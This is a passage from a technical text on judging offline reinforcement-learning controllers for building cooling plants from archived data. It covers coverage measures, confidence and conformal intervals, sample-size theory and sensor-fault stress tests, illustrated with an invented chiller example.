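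In the earlier two-state example, where repeated regression diverged, LSTDQ finds the right answer, $\theta = 0$, in one step. A natural measure of coverage is how close $A$ is to being non-invertible. Amortila and colleagues object that merely rescaling the features changes this number, that it does not depend on where the candidate starts, and that it does not match the measure other researchers had derived for states grouped into bands.

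Their replacement, feature-dynamics coverage, uses $\phi_0$, the candidate's average feature list at the start of a run. Solving the linear equations $A^\top x = \phi_0$ gives a list of numbers $x$, and the coverage is

$$C_\phi^\pi = (1-\gamma)^2\; x^\top \Sigma\, x$$

$C_\phi^\pi$ can also be calculated using a small linear model of the plant. The model is the best linear prediction, fitted to the archive, of the next features from the current ones, with the candidate choosing the next action. The calculation runs this model forward from $\phi_0$ and takes the discounted average of the features along the way. If this average exists, substituting it for $\phi^\pi$ in the leverage formula gives $C_\phi^\pi$. In effect, the measure checks coverage inside the linear model.

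The new measure includes several older ones as special cases. With one feature per combination, it equals the mean squared ratio, so candidate A again gets 6.4. With states grouped into bands, it equals the mean squared ratio in the grouped model, and under Bellman completeness it equals $C_{\text{lin}}$. The evaluation error scales roughly as $\sqrt{C_\phi^\pi / n}$, so $n / C_\phi^\pi$ acts as an effective sample size. An engineer can compute a version of the measure from the archive alone.

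The proposal unifies the formulas, but an engineer still has to choose the features, and the guarantee assumes that the candidate's Q-function is exactly a weighted sum of those features. With added effects, B has a coverage of 17.4 and an apparent 58 effective records. Both figures depend on an assumption about high load that cannot be tested with the archive.

### What to do about a gap

One option is to withhold the score. Steier proposes a gate that a candidate must pass before deployment. If coverage is poor, the engineer should report intervals instead of a single figure and wait for more data. It is best to set the threshold before anyone sees the scores. For instance, a team could decide to give no score to a candidate that would spend more than 2% of its time in combinations with fewer than 20 records. Candidate B, at 40%, would fail, and the team would know that the missing records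 are those at high load and 8 °C, which only the running plant can supply.

Another option is to restrict the candidate to what the archive covers. Using the existing controller's setting wherever B has no support turns B into candidate A, which the archive can score. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) builds a softer restriction into the controller itself. It trains a neural network to recognise state-action combinations that resemble past operation. At each step, the controller picks the action with the highest estimated value after subtracting penalties for leaving that region and for moving the settings too quickly. In simulations of a polymer reactor's start-up and a paper machine's change of grade, it did better on average than the best transition in the historical data. The penalty discourages uncovered actions but doesn't forbid them, so the controller can still choose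 one if its value is overestimated by enough. *DOLCE* (2025) points out a more basic problem with changing the candidate, which is that the score then belongs to a different policy from the one the team set out to test.

The team can also keep the candidate and report the best and worst cases. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits the value into a part that the archive covers and a part that it does not. Ordinary weighting can estimate the covered part. For B it is 0.6 × 90 = 54 kWh an hour, which plain weighting wrongly gave as B's total. For the other part, the simplest assumption is a lower and an upper limit. If the engineers are sure that a high-load hour at 8 °C uses between 150 and 250 kWh, B uses between 54 + 0.4 × 150 = 114 and 54 + 0.4 × 250 = 154 kWh an hour. The existing controller's 139.4 and candidate A's 134 both lie inside that range,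 so the team cannot tell from the archive whether B is an improvement.

Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that the outcome changes smoothly with the situation. For a fixed action, the expected outcomes in two situations may differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them:

$$|m(x_1) - m(x_2)| \le L\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

Suppose that B's high-load hours average 800 kW, and that at 500 kW, the edge of the records, an hour at 8 °C uses 130 kWh. If $L$ = 0.2 kWh for each extra kilowatt, a high-load hour at 8 °C uses between 70 and 190 kWh on average, and B uses between 82 and 130, which is better than A across the whole range. If $L$ = 0.3, B's range is 70 to 142, and B could be better or worse than A. The comparison becomes uncertain when $L$ exceeds about 0.23. If the 6 °C records show a slope of 0.2, B is sure to be better only if the slope at 8 °C is less than a sixth steeper.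 The slope could well be steeper at 8 °C, since warmer water may make the pumps work harder. In two partly simulated tests, Khan and colleagues obtained ranges that contained the true value and were narrower than those from limits alone. Their method covers decisions that do not affect one another, so a plant whose setpoint changes the next hour's load would need wider ranges.

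## How much data is enough?

Candidate A stays within the conditions that the archive covers, but the evidence for it comes from 60 hours at 8 °C. That may be enough to show that warmer water does no harm at low load, but far too little to promise the building's owner a 4% saving. How much data is enough depends on the decision, the candidate, the length of run that the score covers, and how similar neighbouring records are, so the number of rows in the database is a poor guide.

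### The uncertainty in candidate A's saving

Suppose that hourly energy use within each group of the invented archive has a standard deviation of 15 kWh. Both controllers set 6 °C at high load, so those 400 hours cancel out of the comparison. The saving comes from the 54% of hours in which A would replace 6 °C with 8 °C and use 10 kWh less on average, which gives 5.4 kWh an hour overall. If every hour is independent of the others, the standard error of that saving is

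$$0.54 \times 15 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{540} + \tfrac{1}{60}} = 1.10 \text{ kWh}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the saving is 5.4 ± 2.2 kWh, or between 3.2 and 7.6. The 60 hours at 8 °C account for nine tenths of the variance, so even unlimited hours at 6 °C would only narrow the interval to ± 2.0.

Now suppose that the existing controller chose its setpoint once for every six low-load hours, and that whatever made one of those hours expensive, such as humid air around the cooling tower, lasted for all six. Each six-hour block then carries only as much information as one hour. The 60 hours count as 10 and the 540 as 90, and the interval widens to ± 5.3, or from 0.1 to 10.7. This is still slightly too narrow, because the factor 1.96 assumes that the engineer already knows the spread. Estimating the spread separately from the 10 and 90 blocks raises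 the factor to about 2.2 and widens the interval to ± 5.9, which includes zero.

If the controller had instead picked a setpoint at random every hour, a humid spell would have raised energy use at both setpoints, and its effect would have largely cancelled out of the difference. The ± 2.2 interval would then be about right, even though neighbouring hours were similar.

Logging more often does not help, because the data would still cover the same humid spells. A row every five minutes would turn the 1,000 hours into 12,000 rows, and an engineer who treated those rows as independent would report ± 0.6, which would be too narrow.

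If maintaining candidate A costs as much as 3 kWh an hour, an interval from 3.2 to 7.6 kWh an hour supports installing it, but an interval from 0.1 to 10.7 does not settle the question. For candidate B, no number of hours from the same controller would be enough. The horizon also matters, because an engineer who had to weight whole days would have only 42 records.

### Measuring dependence between successive records

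An engineer can estimate the dependence from the archive. The first step is to subtract from each hour's energy use the average of its group, or the prediction of a regression on load and weather. What remains is the part that the evaluation method cannot explain. If $r_k$ is the correlation between remainders $k$ hours apart, the number of successive hours that carry the information of one is

$$\tau = 1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

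and $n$ successive hours are worth about $n/\tau$ independent ones. The sum should stop at a lag $K$ where the correlations have faded to noise. If a fraction 0.71 of any deviation persists into the next hour, the correlations are 0.71, 0.51, 0.36 and so on, and $\tau$ is 6.

Averages over longer blocks can be used to check $\tau$. If hourly values have a standard deviation of 15 kWh, daily averages will have a standard deviation of about 3 kWh when the hours are independent and about 7 kWh when $\tau$ = 6.

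For weighted or doubly robust scores, the correlations should be calculated from each record's contribution to the score, because a record with weight 0 adds nothing to a weighted average however closely it resembles its neighbours. The correction for dependence is applied in addition to the correction for unequal weights. For candidate A, the archive's effective sample size was 156 hours after correcting for weights, and dividing by $\tau$ = 6 reduces it to 26.

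This calculation does not account for slow changes. A heat exchanger that gets dirtier all year, or an unusually mild summer, produces correlations over months that a one-year archive is too short to measure. Such an archive contains only one summer, so it cannot be used to estimate how much summers vary.

### Bootstrap, concentration bounds and conformal intervals

The formula above works for averages. A standard error is hard to derive for a score from fitted Q evaluation, because the score passes through many rounds of regression. In *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021) use the bootstrap instead, resampling whole runs rather than single rows.

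In a test on a small grid game, resampling whole runs closely reproduced the true distribution of errors, while resampling single transitions gave an irregular and wrong one, because transitions within a run depend on each other. The building study by Chen and colleagues resampled single rows, which is safe only if the plant model's errors in successive rows are independent.

A cooling plant rarely stops, so its archive doesn't divide naturally into separate runs. The usual substitute is a block bootstrap, which cuts the archive into days or weeks and resamples those. Each block should be much longer than the dependence lasts, which can be checked in practice by lengthening the blocks until the interval stops widening. There must also be enough blocks. Hao and colleagues found that intervals from only 10 runs were too narrow, and they recommend the method for more than 50. The invented archive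 has only 42 daily blocks, which is too few, and a full year has 52 weekly blocks, which is barely enough.

The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that the interval's coverage approaches the stated level as the number of runs grows. The proof assumes independent runs and Bellman completeness for linear functions. An engineer can also score two controllers on each resampled archive and record the difference, so that conditions common to both, such as A's high-load hours, cancel out.

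A concentration bound holds for archives of any size. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, applies to $n$ independent values that lie within a known range of width $R$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their average is within

$$R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true mean. If an hour at low load always uses between 50 and 150 kWh, the 60 hours at 8 °C give an average of 90 ± 17.5 kWh at 95% confidence. The standard-error formula gives ± 3.8. Even an engineer who knew the mean at 6 °C exactly would need 185 independent hours at 8 °C before this bound could confirm a difference of 10 kWh, where the standard-error formula would need nine. The bound ignores the actual spread of the data and allows for the worst distribution within the range. Importance weights make matters worse because they multiply the range, by 10 for candidate A and by astronomical factors over whole runs.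 In their experiments, Hao and colleagues got much narrower intervals from the bootstrap than from concentration inequalities, even when the candidate was the existing controller.

Conformal prediction answers a different question. A confidence interval describes the average over many runs, while a prediction interval describes one future run. An owner who pays a penalty for exceeding a peak load on any single day needs the latter. To predict the next low-load hour under candidate A, an engineer could proceed as follows:

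1. Fit a model of hourly energy use on other data.
2. Calculate its absolute error in each of the 60 hours at 8 °C.
3. Sort the 60 errors and take the 58th smallest, because 95% of 61 (the 60 hours plus the new one) rounds up to 58.
4. Report the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

If the hours are exchangeable (their order carries no information), the prediction interval contains the new hour's energy use at least 95% of the time, for any model and any distribution of energy use. A bad model only makes the interval wider. With a spread of 15 kWh, the interval is about ±30 kWh, and more data will not shrink it much because individual hours vary that much.

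If six-hour blocks are the independent unit, there are only 10 of them at 8 °C. A 95% interval needs the eleventh-smallest error, because 95% of 11 rounds up to 11. With only 10 errors, that interval is infinitely wide, though a 90% interval is finite. The infinite width shows that there is too little data for a 95% interval, whereas a bootstrap on the same 10 blocks would give a plausible range despite the shortage.

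Keeping only matching records works because candidate A is deterministic. Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-policy Prediction*, show that the same selection gives the wrong mixture of outcomes for a randomised candidate, and they design a selection rule that corrects this. Their guarantee is exact in finite samples if the engineer knows the existing controller's action probabilities, but only asymptotic if these are estimated. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, weight whole runs by how much more likely each total reward is under the candidate than under the existing controller. Errors in the weights lower the interval's coverage by at most half the average absolute error. A nominal 90% interval whose weights are off by 0.1 on average still contains the total reward at least 85% of the time. The method requires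 independent runs and full overlap between the two controllers, and the weights are harder to estimate for long runs.

| Method | What the interval is for | Guarantee | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error with $\tau$ | Average cost | Approximate, for large archives | A good estimate of the dependence |
| Block bootstrap | Average cost | Asymptotic | More than about 50 nearly independent blocks |
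| Concentration bound | Average cost | Any archive size | Independent records and a known range |
| Conformal prediction | One future run | Any archive size, with known weights | Exchangeable or independent runs, and overlap |

All four measure only chance variation. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) separates statistical uncertainty from causal uncertainty, which would remain even with infinite data. If humidity was not logged, for example, more records would only narrow the interval around a wrong estimate of the saving.

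### Sample sizes that suffice

Theorists ask how many records guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. Steier observes that nearly all the answers follow one template:

$$N \approx \text{coverage} \times \text{complexity} \times H^p \times \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} \times \log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in a run, the power $p$ depends on the setting, and complexity measures the size of the model family, for example by its number of features. Halving the error takes four times as much data, while a much smaller $\delta$ takes only a little more.

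The invented plant has runs of one step, so the template becomes a formula that an engineer can use. With a mean squared visitation ratio $C$ of 6.4 for candidate A, a 95% interval of $\pm\varepsilon$ for its energy use needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 15^2 \times C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

independent hours. An interval of ± 1 kWh takes about 5,500 hours, or seven and a half months. With $\tau$ = 6 it takes nearly four years.

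A simple argument shows why the amount of data needed depends on coverage. Suppose the candidate would spend 1% of its time in a situation that makes up one row in 10,000 of the archive, a visitation ratio of 100. If a step there could go either very well or very badly, the score depends on which, and the archive needs about 10,000 rows before the engineer can expect to see the situation once. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) use this argument for plants with few distinct states, where coverage determines how much data an evaluation needs.

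With many states, the guarantees become more demanding. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* gives a sufficient number of whole runs, up to logarithmic factors:

$$n \approx \frac{C_0^5\, H^7\, d^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $C_0$ is the largest visitation ratio over all policies and $d$ the number of features. For a ratio of 10, a day of 24 hourly steps, 10 features and an error of 4% of the largest possible total, this comes to roughly $5 \times 10^{17}$ days. Nobody should read the figure as a data requirement, because bounds of this kind cover the worst plant that satisfies the assumptions. They are useful for showing how the requirement grows. Here, doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 128.

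### When good coverage is not enough

Under weaker assumptions, the number of records needed can grow much faster than that. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that the Q-function of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and that the archive covers all the features as evenly as possible. They prove that any evaluation method may still need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records to estimate a candidate's value to within a fixed error.

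The construction has $m = d/2$ ordinary states and one special state at each step. The archive contains every ordinary state but none of the special states. The candidate policy starts in the special state and moves to the next special state at each step. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features divided by $\sqrt m$. Because Q-functions are linear, its value must be $\sqrt m$ times the average value of the ordinary states. One action leads from every ordinary state to the next step's special state, so the larger value carries back to the ordinary states of the step before, and linearity multiplies it by $\sqrt m$ again for that step's special state.

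With eight features, $m$ is 4 and the value doubles at every step. At the last step, each ordinary state gives a random reward of +1 or −1, with an average of either zero or $2^{-H}$. The candidate's value is 0 if the average is zero, but the doubling raises it to 1 if the average is $2^{-H}$. The archive differs between the two cases only in that average, and telling them apart takes about $4^H$ rewards. For 10 steps that is about a million records, and for 24 steps about $3 \times 10^{14}$. Fitted Q evaluation with linear regression remains unbiased here, but its variance grows exponentially.

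The special state resembles candidate B's empty cell, which looked well covered in the regression's features. The extrapolation in the invented plant happens once per hour and does not compound, but in the construction each extrapolation builds on the one before. The feature-dynamics coverage of Amortila and colleagues detects the problem. Running the fitted linear model forward multiplies the length of the special state's feature vector by $\sqrt m$ at every step, so a version of the measure for fixed-length runs becomes enormous.

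The two assumptions that Wang, Foster and Kakade give to make evaluation feasible again are Bellman completeness, which stops errors from growing from step to step, and that the candidate stays close to the archive. Their error bound multiplies together one factor per step, which measures how far the candidate's next features stray from the recorded ones. Over 24 steps, a factor of 1.05 multiplies the bound by 3.2, but a factor of 2 multiplies it by nearly 17 million. A small change to the existing controller is therefore much easier to evaluate than a large one, even when both pass the same check on features.

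Foster and colleagues showed in 2021 that the amount of data needed can be large even when coverage is not measured by features. In their example, no policy's visitation ratio exceeds 16 and a family of only two functions contains the Q-function of every policy, yet the number of records needed grows at least with the cube root of the number of states. A plant with dozens of continuous sensors has practically unlimited states. The problem needs only three steps to appear. It arises because their archive includes situations that no controller could reach, and these produce misleading correlations with the reachable ones. For archives that real policies recorded, they prove a weaker bound, under which the number of records needed can be exponential in the coverage ratio or the length of the horizon. They state both results for learning a good controller and note that the first construction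 extends to evaluation.

Whole runs show what led to what, but they do not help in the worst case if the only guarantee about the function family is that it contains the candidate's own Q-function. Jia and colleagues construct plants where the visitation ratio grows only as the cube of the number of steps, while the number of records needed grows exponentially. In a large plant, each situation occurs at most once in the records, so the engineer cannot tell two situations apart if every function in the family gives them the same value. The best available method merges such situations. The amount of data needed then depends on the coverage of the merged plant, which can be exponentially worse than that of the original.

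Whole runs do help if the Q-functions of all policies are linear in the features. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) proves this for learning a controller. The 2025 bound quoted above extends the result to evaluation when the engineer knows the existing controller's probabilities.

| Coverage | Q-functions in the family | Archive | Records needed for evaluation |
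|---|---|---|---|
| All features | Every policy's, linear | Separate steps | Exponential in the number of steps |
| All situations and actions | Every policy's | Separate steps | Grows with the number of states |
| The candidate's situations and actions | Only the candidate's | Whole runs | Exponential in the number of steps |
| All situations and actions | Every policy's, linear | Whole runs, known probabilities | Polynomial |
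| All features | Bellman complete for the candidate | Separate steps | Polynomial |

These results are worst cases, and a building that loses a tenth of any extra warmth every hour behaves very differently from a plant that doubles small differences. But because the results rule out a universal guarantee, a team cannot conclude from the number of rows alone, however large, that a long-horizon score is right. It needs evidence from its own plant.

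### Experiments with more and less data

In *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) varied the size and quality of the archive for two simulated buildings, a mixed-use block in Greece and a two-zone data centre. They trained controllers with conservative Q-learning on weather from four places and tested them on weather from a fifth. Cutting the archive from a million transitions to 100,000 made little difference. The data centre's controller acts six times an hour, so 100,000 transitions cover about two years of operation.

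To vary quality, they added random noise to the actions of a well-trained controller in a fraction of steps. Archives with some noise produced better learned controllers than archives of nearly perfect operation. The best fraction was 5% to 20% of steps in the data centre, with smaller fractions working best for larger noise, and 30% to 50% in the mixed-use building. A moderate amount of randomness also worked best in the press-hardening experiments of Nievas and colleagues, and at the cooling plants of Luo and colleagues a smaller but more varied archive produced better models. *Learning to Control Autonomous Fleets from Observation via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that data from a medium-quality policy led to better vehicle dispatching in New York and Shenzhen than data from a high-quality one.

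The two-year figure should not become a rule for real buildings. Wang, Li and colleagues tested the controller in the simulator after every training epoch and kept the best result, which a team with only an archive cannot do. Their archives came from a trained controller with deliberately added noise, whereas most buildings run on fixed rules. They also measured how well the learned controllers performed, not how accurately an offline score would have predicted it.

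More data does not always help. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), offline learners on long simulated tasks stopped improving as their archives grew, even with larger networks, because errors in the estimated values accumulate over the horizon. According to the survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), the largest archives in that work held a billion transitions. Results improved substantially when the learners summed several recorded rewards before relying on an estimate, so that fewer estimates were chained together. A back-test can shorten its chain in a similar way if the candidate needs to act only once an hour, which means 24 decisions a day instead of the 288 required at five-minute intervals.

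### A procedure for one archive

The first step, before computing any scores, is to identify the smallest saving that would change the decision. The archive's minimum detectable difference is the true saving for which a 95% interval would exclude zero four times out of five, or about 2.8 standard errors. For candidate A, it is 3.1 kWh an hour if the hours are independent and 7.6 if six hours count as one independent observation. In the latter case, a real saving of 5.4 kWh an hour would appear clearly positive only about half the time, so an inconclusive back-test would be weak evidence against A.

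The next step is a learning curve, in which the engineer repeats the evaluation on growing portions of the archive in order of time. For the invented plant, the half-width of the 95% interval for A's saving should shrink like this:

| Hours in the archive | Independent hours | Six hours count as one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.1 kWh | 7.5 kWh |
| 1,000 | 2.2 kWh | 5.3 kWh |
| 2,000 | 1.5 kWh | 3.7 kWh |
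| 4,000 | 1.1 kWh | 2.6 kWh |
| 8,000 | 0.8 kWh | 1.9 kWh |

If the interval's width falls more slowly than one over the square root of the number of hours, the dependence between hours lasts longer than the engineer assumed or a few heavy weights dominate. If the width falls as expected but the score keeps drifting, the plant or the weather is changing, and an interval computed from the whole archive is too narrow. An engineer using a learned plant model should refit it on each portion of the archive and plot the candidate's score as well as the prediction error, since the error can level off while the score still moves.

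Holding out a season checks for errors that the interval doesn't cover. The engineer fits the evaluation method without one whole season, uses it to estimate the existing controller's energy use in that season, and compares the estimate with the meter readings. In the simulations of Wang, Li and colleagues, the choice of weather file affected the quality of recorded runs more than the added noise did, which is a good reason to split by season. It also helps to calculate the candidate's saving separately for each season, because a saving that comes entirely from one mild spring is less likely to recur the next year than one that appears in all four seasons.

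If the minimum detectable difference is still larger than the saving that matters, the team can estimate how much more data it needs. Counting every six hours as one observation, candidate A's archive needs 960 more hours (40 days) under the old controller to detect a saving of 5.4 kWh reliably. If the operator instead chose between 6 and 8 °C with equal probability for each six-hour block at low load, about ten days would be enough. Setting 8 °C in every low-load hour would take only five days, but the team could then mistake the effect of a humid week for an effect of the setpoint.

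## How do sensor errors change the recommended actions?

A candidate controller with good coverage and enough data can still choose badly in operation, because it acts on sensor readings and some of them will be wrong. Engineers can test for this before deploying the controller by deliberately corrupting archived readings and seeing which recommendations change. These tests treat the original archived readings as correct, so they don't address errors that were already in the archive when the controller learned from it.

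### Kinds of sensor error

In the records of their two cooling plants, Luo and colleagues found missing readings, physically impossible values, sudden jumps, sensors stuck on one value, and sensors whose units differed from those of the operating limits. Most of these faults have simple formulas. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) defines ten faults, including several versions of drift, scaling and saturation. The table lists the main ones and adds gaps, delays and wrong units. In the formulas, $x_t$ is the true value and $y_t$ is the reading.

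| Fault | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | $y_t = x_t + b$ | A load meter always reads 40 kW low |
| Drift | $y_t = x_t + c\,t$ | A thermometer's error grows by 0.1 °C a month |
| Scaling | $y_t = g\,x_t$ | A flow meter reads 5% low |
| Noise | $y_t = x_t + \varepsilon_t$ | Readings scatter around the true value |
| Outliers | $y_t = x_t$, plus a rare large jump | One room reading of 90 °C |
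| Saturation | $y_t = \min(x_t, m)$ | A meter cannot read above 900 kW |
| Stuck value | $y_t$ = constant | A meter repeats 480 kW all day |
| Gap | none | The network fails for an hour |
| Delay | $y_t = x_{t-d}$ | Readings arrive 20 minutes late |
| Wrong units | $y_t = (x_t - 32)/1.8$ | A thermometer sends Celsius to a controller that expects Fahrenheit |

Wrong units can disable a safety check without any sign of trouble. If the upper limit is 45 °F but the thermometer reports Celsius, water at 40 °C passes the check because 40 is less than 45, even though the limit is about 7 °C.

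A delay matters most when the plant is changing quickly. If the load rises by 120 kW an hour, a reading that is 20 minutes old is 40 kW low. Software that fills in missing readings can also introduce a delay. When a reading was missing, Luo and colleagues' system reused an earlier value from within a set period, which is harmless on a steady afternoon but less so on a Monday morning, when the load is changing. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports that performance fell as readings were delayed by up to 20 time steps in four simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and walking. Those controllers were trained with the delay in place, so a candidate trained without one would probably do worse when readings arrive late.

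### Replaying the archive with injected faults

The standard test replays the archive twice. The first replay uses the readings as recorded. For the second, the engineer applies one of the formulas above to one sensor, then compares the two sets of actions row by row. With $s_t$ for the recorded readings and $\tilde s_t$ for the corrupted ones, the share of decisions that change is

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|\pi(\tilde s_t) - \pi(s_t)| > \delta\,\big]$$

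where $\delta$ is the smallest change in the action that matters and the bracket counts 1 when the condition holds. A report should also give the average size of the changes, the number of operating limits that the new actions break, and the number of new actions that fall into coverage gaps. Whether an action breaks a limit depends on the true state of the plant, so the engineer has to check limits against the clean readings. The controller's own safety rules see only the corrupted ones.

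The corrupted readings should enter where live readings would, before any cleaning and safety rules. In Ali and colleagues' hotel system, a replay arranges archived data in the same table as a live request and calls the same function, so the cleaning step catches the same faults in a replay as it would in operation.

In the invented cooling plant, suppose that 50 of the 400 high-load hours had a true load between 500 and 540 kW, and that the load meter reads 40 kW low. Candidate A, which sets 8 °C whenever the load is below 500 kW, now sets 8 °C in those 50 hours. Suppose also that another 50 hours had a load between 460 and 500 kW, so the archive has about 1.25 hours for every kilowatt on both sides of the threshold. Three faults then give the following results for candidate A:

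| Fault in the load meter | Hours in which the decision changes | Change | New actions in a coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 40 kW low | 50 | 6 °C to 8 °C | 50 |
| Reads 40 kW high | 50 | 8 °C to 6 °C | 0 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 40 kW | about 40 | either way | about 20 |

In each of the first two rows, 5% of decisions change, and by the same amount, but the consequences differ. A meter that reads high makes the plant run colder water than necessary, which uses about 10 kWh more in each of the 50 affected hours. Averaged over the whole archive, that is 0.5 kWh an hour out of a saving of 5.4 kWh. A meter that reads low leads the plant to a combination that isn't in the archive, so the effect on energy use is unknown. The plant allows both setpoints, so none of these changes breaks a setpoint limit.

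Candidate B always sets 8 °C, so faults in the load meter never change its decisions. A low $F$ can therefore mean that a controller ignores the sensor.

A controller with a faulty sensor is in effect a different candidate, $\tilde\pi(s) = \pi(s + e)$, where $e$ is the reading error, so the methods for scoring candidates apply to it, with the same weaknesses. If the 50 affected hours used the high-load average of 200 kWh, plain weighting gives them weight 0 and scores candidate A at 124 kWh an hour with the faulty meter and 134 with a working one. The fault appears to save energy because those 50 hours have dropped out of the sum. With the earlier limits of 150 and 250 kWh for a high-load hour at 8 °C, the true figure for the faulty meter is between 131.5 and 136.5 kWh an hour.

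### Sensitivity, and where it misleads

For small errors and a smooth controller, the change in the action is roughly the controller's sensitivity times the reading error. With several sensors, the effects add up:

$$\Delta a \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s_j}\, e_j$$

Here $e_j$ is the error in reading $j$, and the derivative is how much the action changes per unit of that reading. An engineer can estimate the derivative by changing the reading slightly and dividing the change in the action by the change in the reading. If a heating controller raises its water temperature by 4 °C for every degree that a room is below target, a room thermometer that reads 0.5 °C low raises the water temperature by 2 °C. If the same controller lowers the water temperature by 0.5 °C for every degree that the outdoor temperature rises, an outdoor thermometer that is wrong by 2 °C changes the water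 temperature by only 1 °C. The engineer can multiply each derivative by a plausible error to decide which sensor to calibrate first.

The approximation fails for candidate A. A small change in load affects its setpoint only at 500 kW, so its sensitivity is zero in practically every row, and the formula gives zero effect for any error. Near a switching threshold, it is better to count the hours in which the decision changes. If the archive has $h$ hours per kilowatt around the threshold, a bias of $b$ changes about $h|b|$ decisions, and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes about $0.8\,h\sigma$. The table's 50 and 40 hours come from these formulas.

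Learned controllers can have thresholds that nobody explicitly programmed. Luo and colleagues' controller compares predicted energy use, so when two very different combinations of settings have almost equal predictions, a tiny reading error can change which one it recommends. The settings also move in fixed steps, so a small error either disappears in the rounding or changes a setting by a full step.

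The effect of a sensor error also depends on rate limits and the controller's memory. Under Ali and colleagues' ten-point limit on each valve movement, a false reading that lasts one five-minute cycle can move the valve only slightly, but one that lasts an hour can move it from fully closed to fully open. Their controller uses the last twenty steps (100 minutes) of readings and actions, so a bad reading can affect decisions long after the sensor has recovered. An engineer who corrupts one row and looks only at that row's action will miss these effects.

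### What feedback does to an error

Replay also ignores the plant's response to the changed action. A small example shows how much this can matter. Let $x$ be the amount by which a room is above its target temperature and $u$ the change in heating from its usual level. The room keeps nine tenths of its deviation from one step to the next, and the controller reduces the heating when the room reads warm:

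$$x' = 0.9x + 0.2u, \qquad u = -(x + e)$$

The thermometer reads too warm by $e = 0.6$ °C. Suppose the archive comes from a period when the room was on target, so $x$ is close to 0 in every row. The controller would leave the heating alone if the readings were correct, but the error makes it recommend −0.6 in every row. Replay therefore shows a lasting action change of −0.6, but not how the room's temperature would respond.

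In closed loop, reduced heating cools the room, the reading falls, and the controller restores part of the heating:

| Step | True deviation $x$ | Reading $x + e$ | Action $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 1 | −0.12 | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 5 | −0.33 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| 10 | −0.39 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Settled | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

Replay overstates the change in the action by a factor of three and does not show that the room ends up 0.4 °C too cold. On the same thermometer, the room would appear 0.2 °C too warm.

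For a plant $x' = \alpha x + \beta u$ with controller $u = -k(x+e)$, the settled values are

$$x = -\frac{\beta k}{1-\alpha+\beta k}\,e, \qquad u = -\frac{k(1-\alpha)}{1-\alpha+\beta k}\,e$$

When $\alpha$ is close to 1, as in a well-insulated tank, the lasting change in the action is almost zero and the plant's true state is off by almost the full sensor error. Replay is most misleading in this case. Many industrial loops also keep adjusting until the reading equals the target, which in this example would keep the room 0.6 °C too cold.

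*Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) simulated a sensor that began to drift while the physical system stayed the same. A controller that planned with a fixed model then had a persistent tracking error. A more cautious version still found plans within its limits but could not correct the bias either.

An engineer can include feedback by injecting the error inside a learned plant model. At each step the candidate receives the model's state plus the error, the model moves on from its own state, and the cost also comes from that state:

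$$a_t = \pi(\hat s_t + e_t), \qquad \hat s_{t+1} = \hat f(\hat s_t, a_t, w_t), \qquad \text{cost} = c(\hat s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

Scoring with the corrupted readings instead would repeat the mistake of the person watching the faulty thermometer.

Two simulation studies followed this design with random noise and got opposite results. In *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026), a simple control law for the flow around a cylinder used one noisy measurement of lift. Noise equal to 59% of the signal's normal variation reduced the law's benefit by only about 5%. In *Toward Goal-Agnostic Joint-Embedding Predictive Control of Partial Differential Equations* (2026), a controller had to hold a flow's kinetic energy at a target. Its error was 2.7% with clean measurements, 46–64% with noise of 5–15%, and 60–85% with 5–25% of the measured points missing. Although the noise was random, it also gave the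 actions a large steady bias. The paper's explanation is that the energy was estimated from measurements compressed by a neural network, using a formula fitted only to clean data. Engineers therefore cannot assume that zero-mean noise will average out, and need to test the controller in question.

A learned controller can adapt to a sensor's bias, so correcting the bias can then cause control errors. At one of Luo and colleagues' plants, the thermometer at a chiller's outlet read 2 °F higher than the one in the common supply pipe, where the building's 45 °F limit applied. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave 45 °F in the common pipe. If a technician then recalibrated the outlet thermometer, the same setpoint would produce 47 °F water, above the limit, until the controller learned the new relationship. A list of injected faults should therefore include the removal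 of known biases.

### A stress test of a digital twin

*Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) is the most detailed recent test for buildings. Its digital twin simulates 20 zones over 30 days in 15-minute steps and is not calibrated to any real building. People in a zone raise its carbon dioxide level. When the level is at or above 1,000 parts per million (ppm), the controller multiplies the ventilation rate by 1.8, up to a cap.

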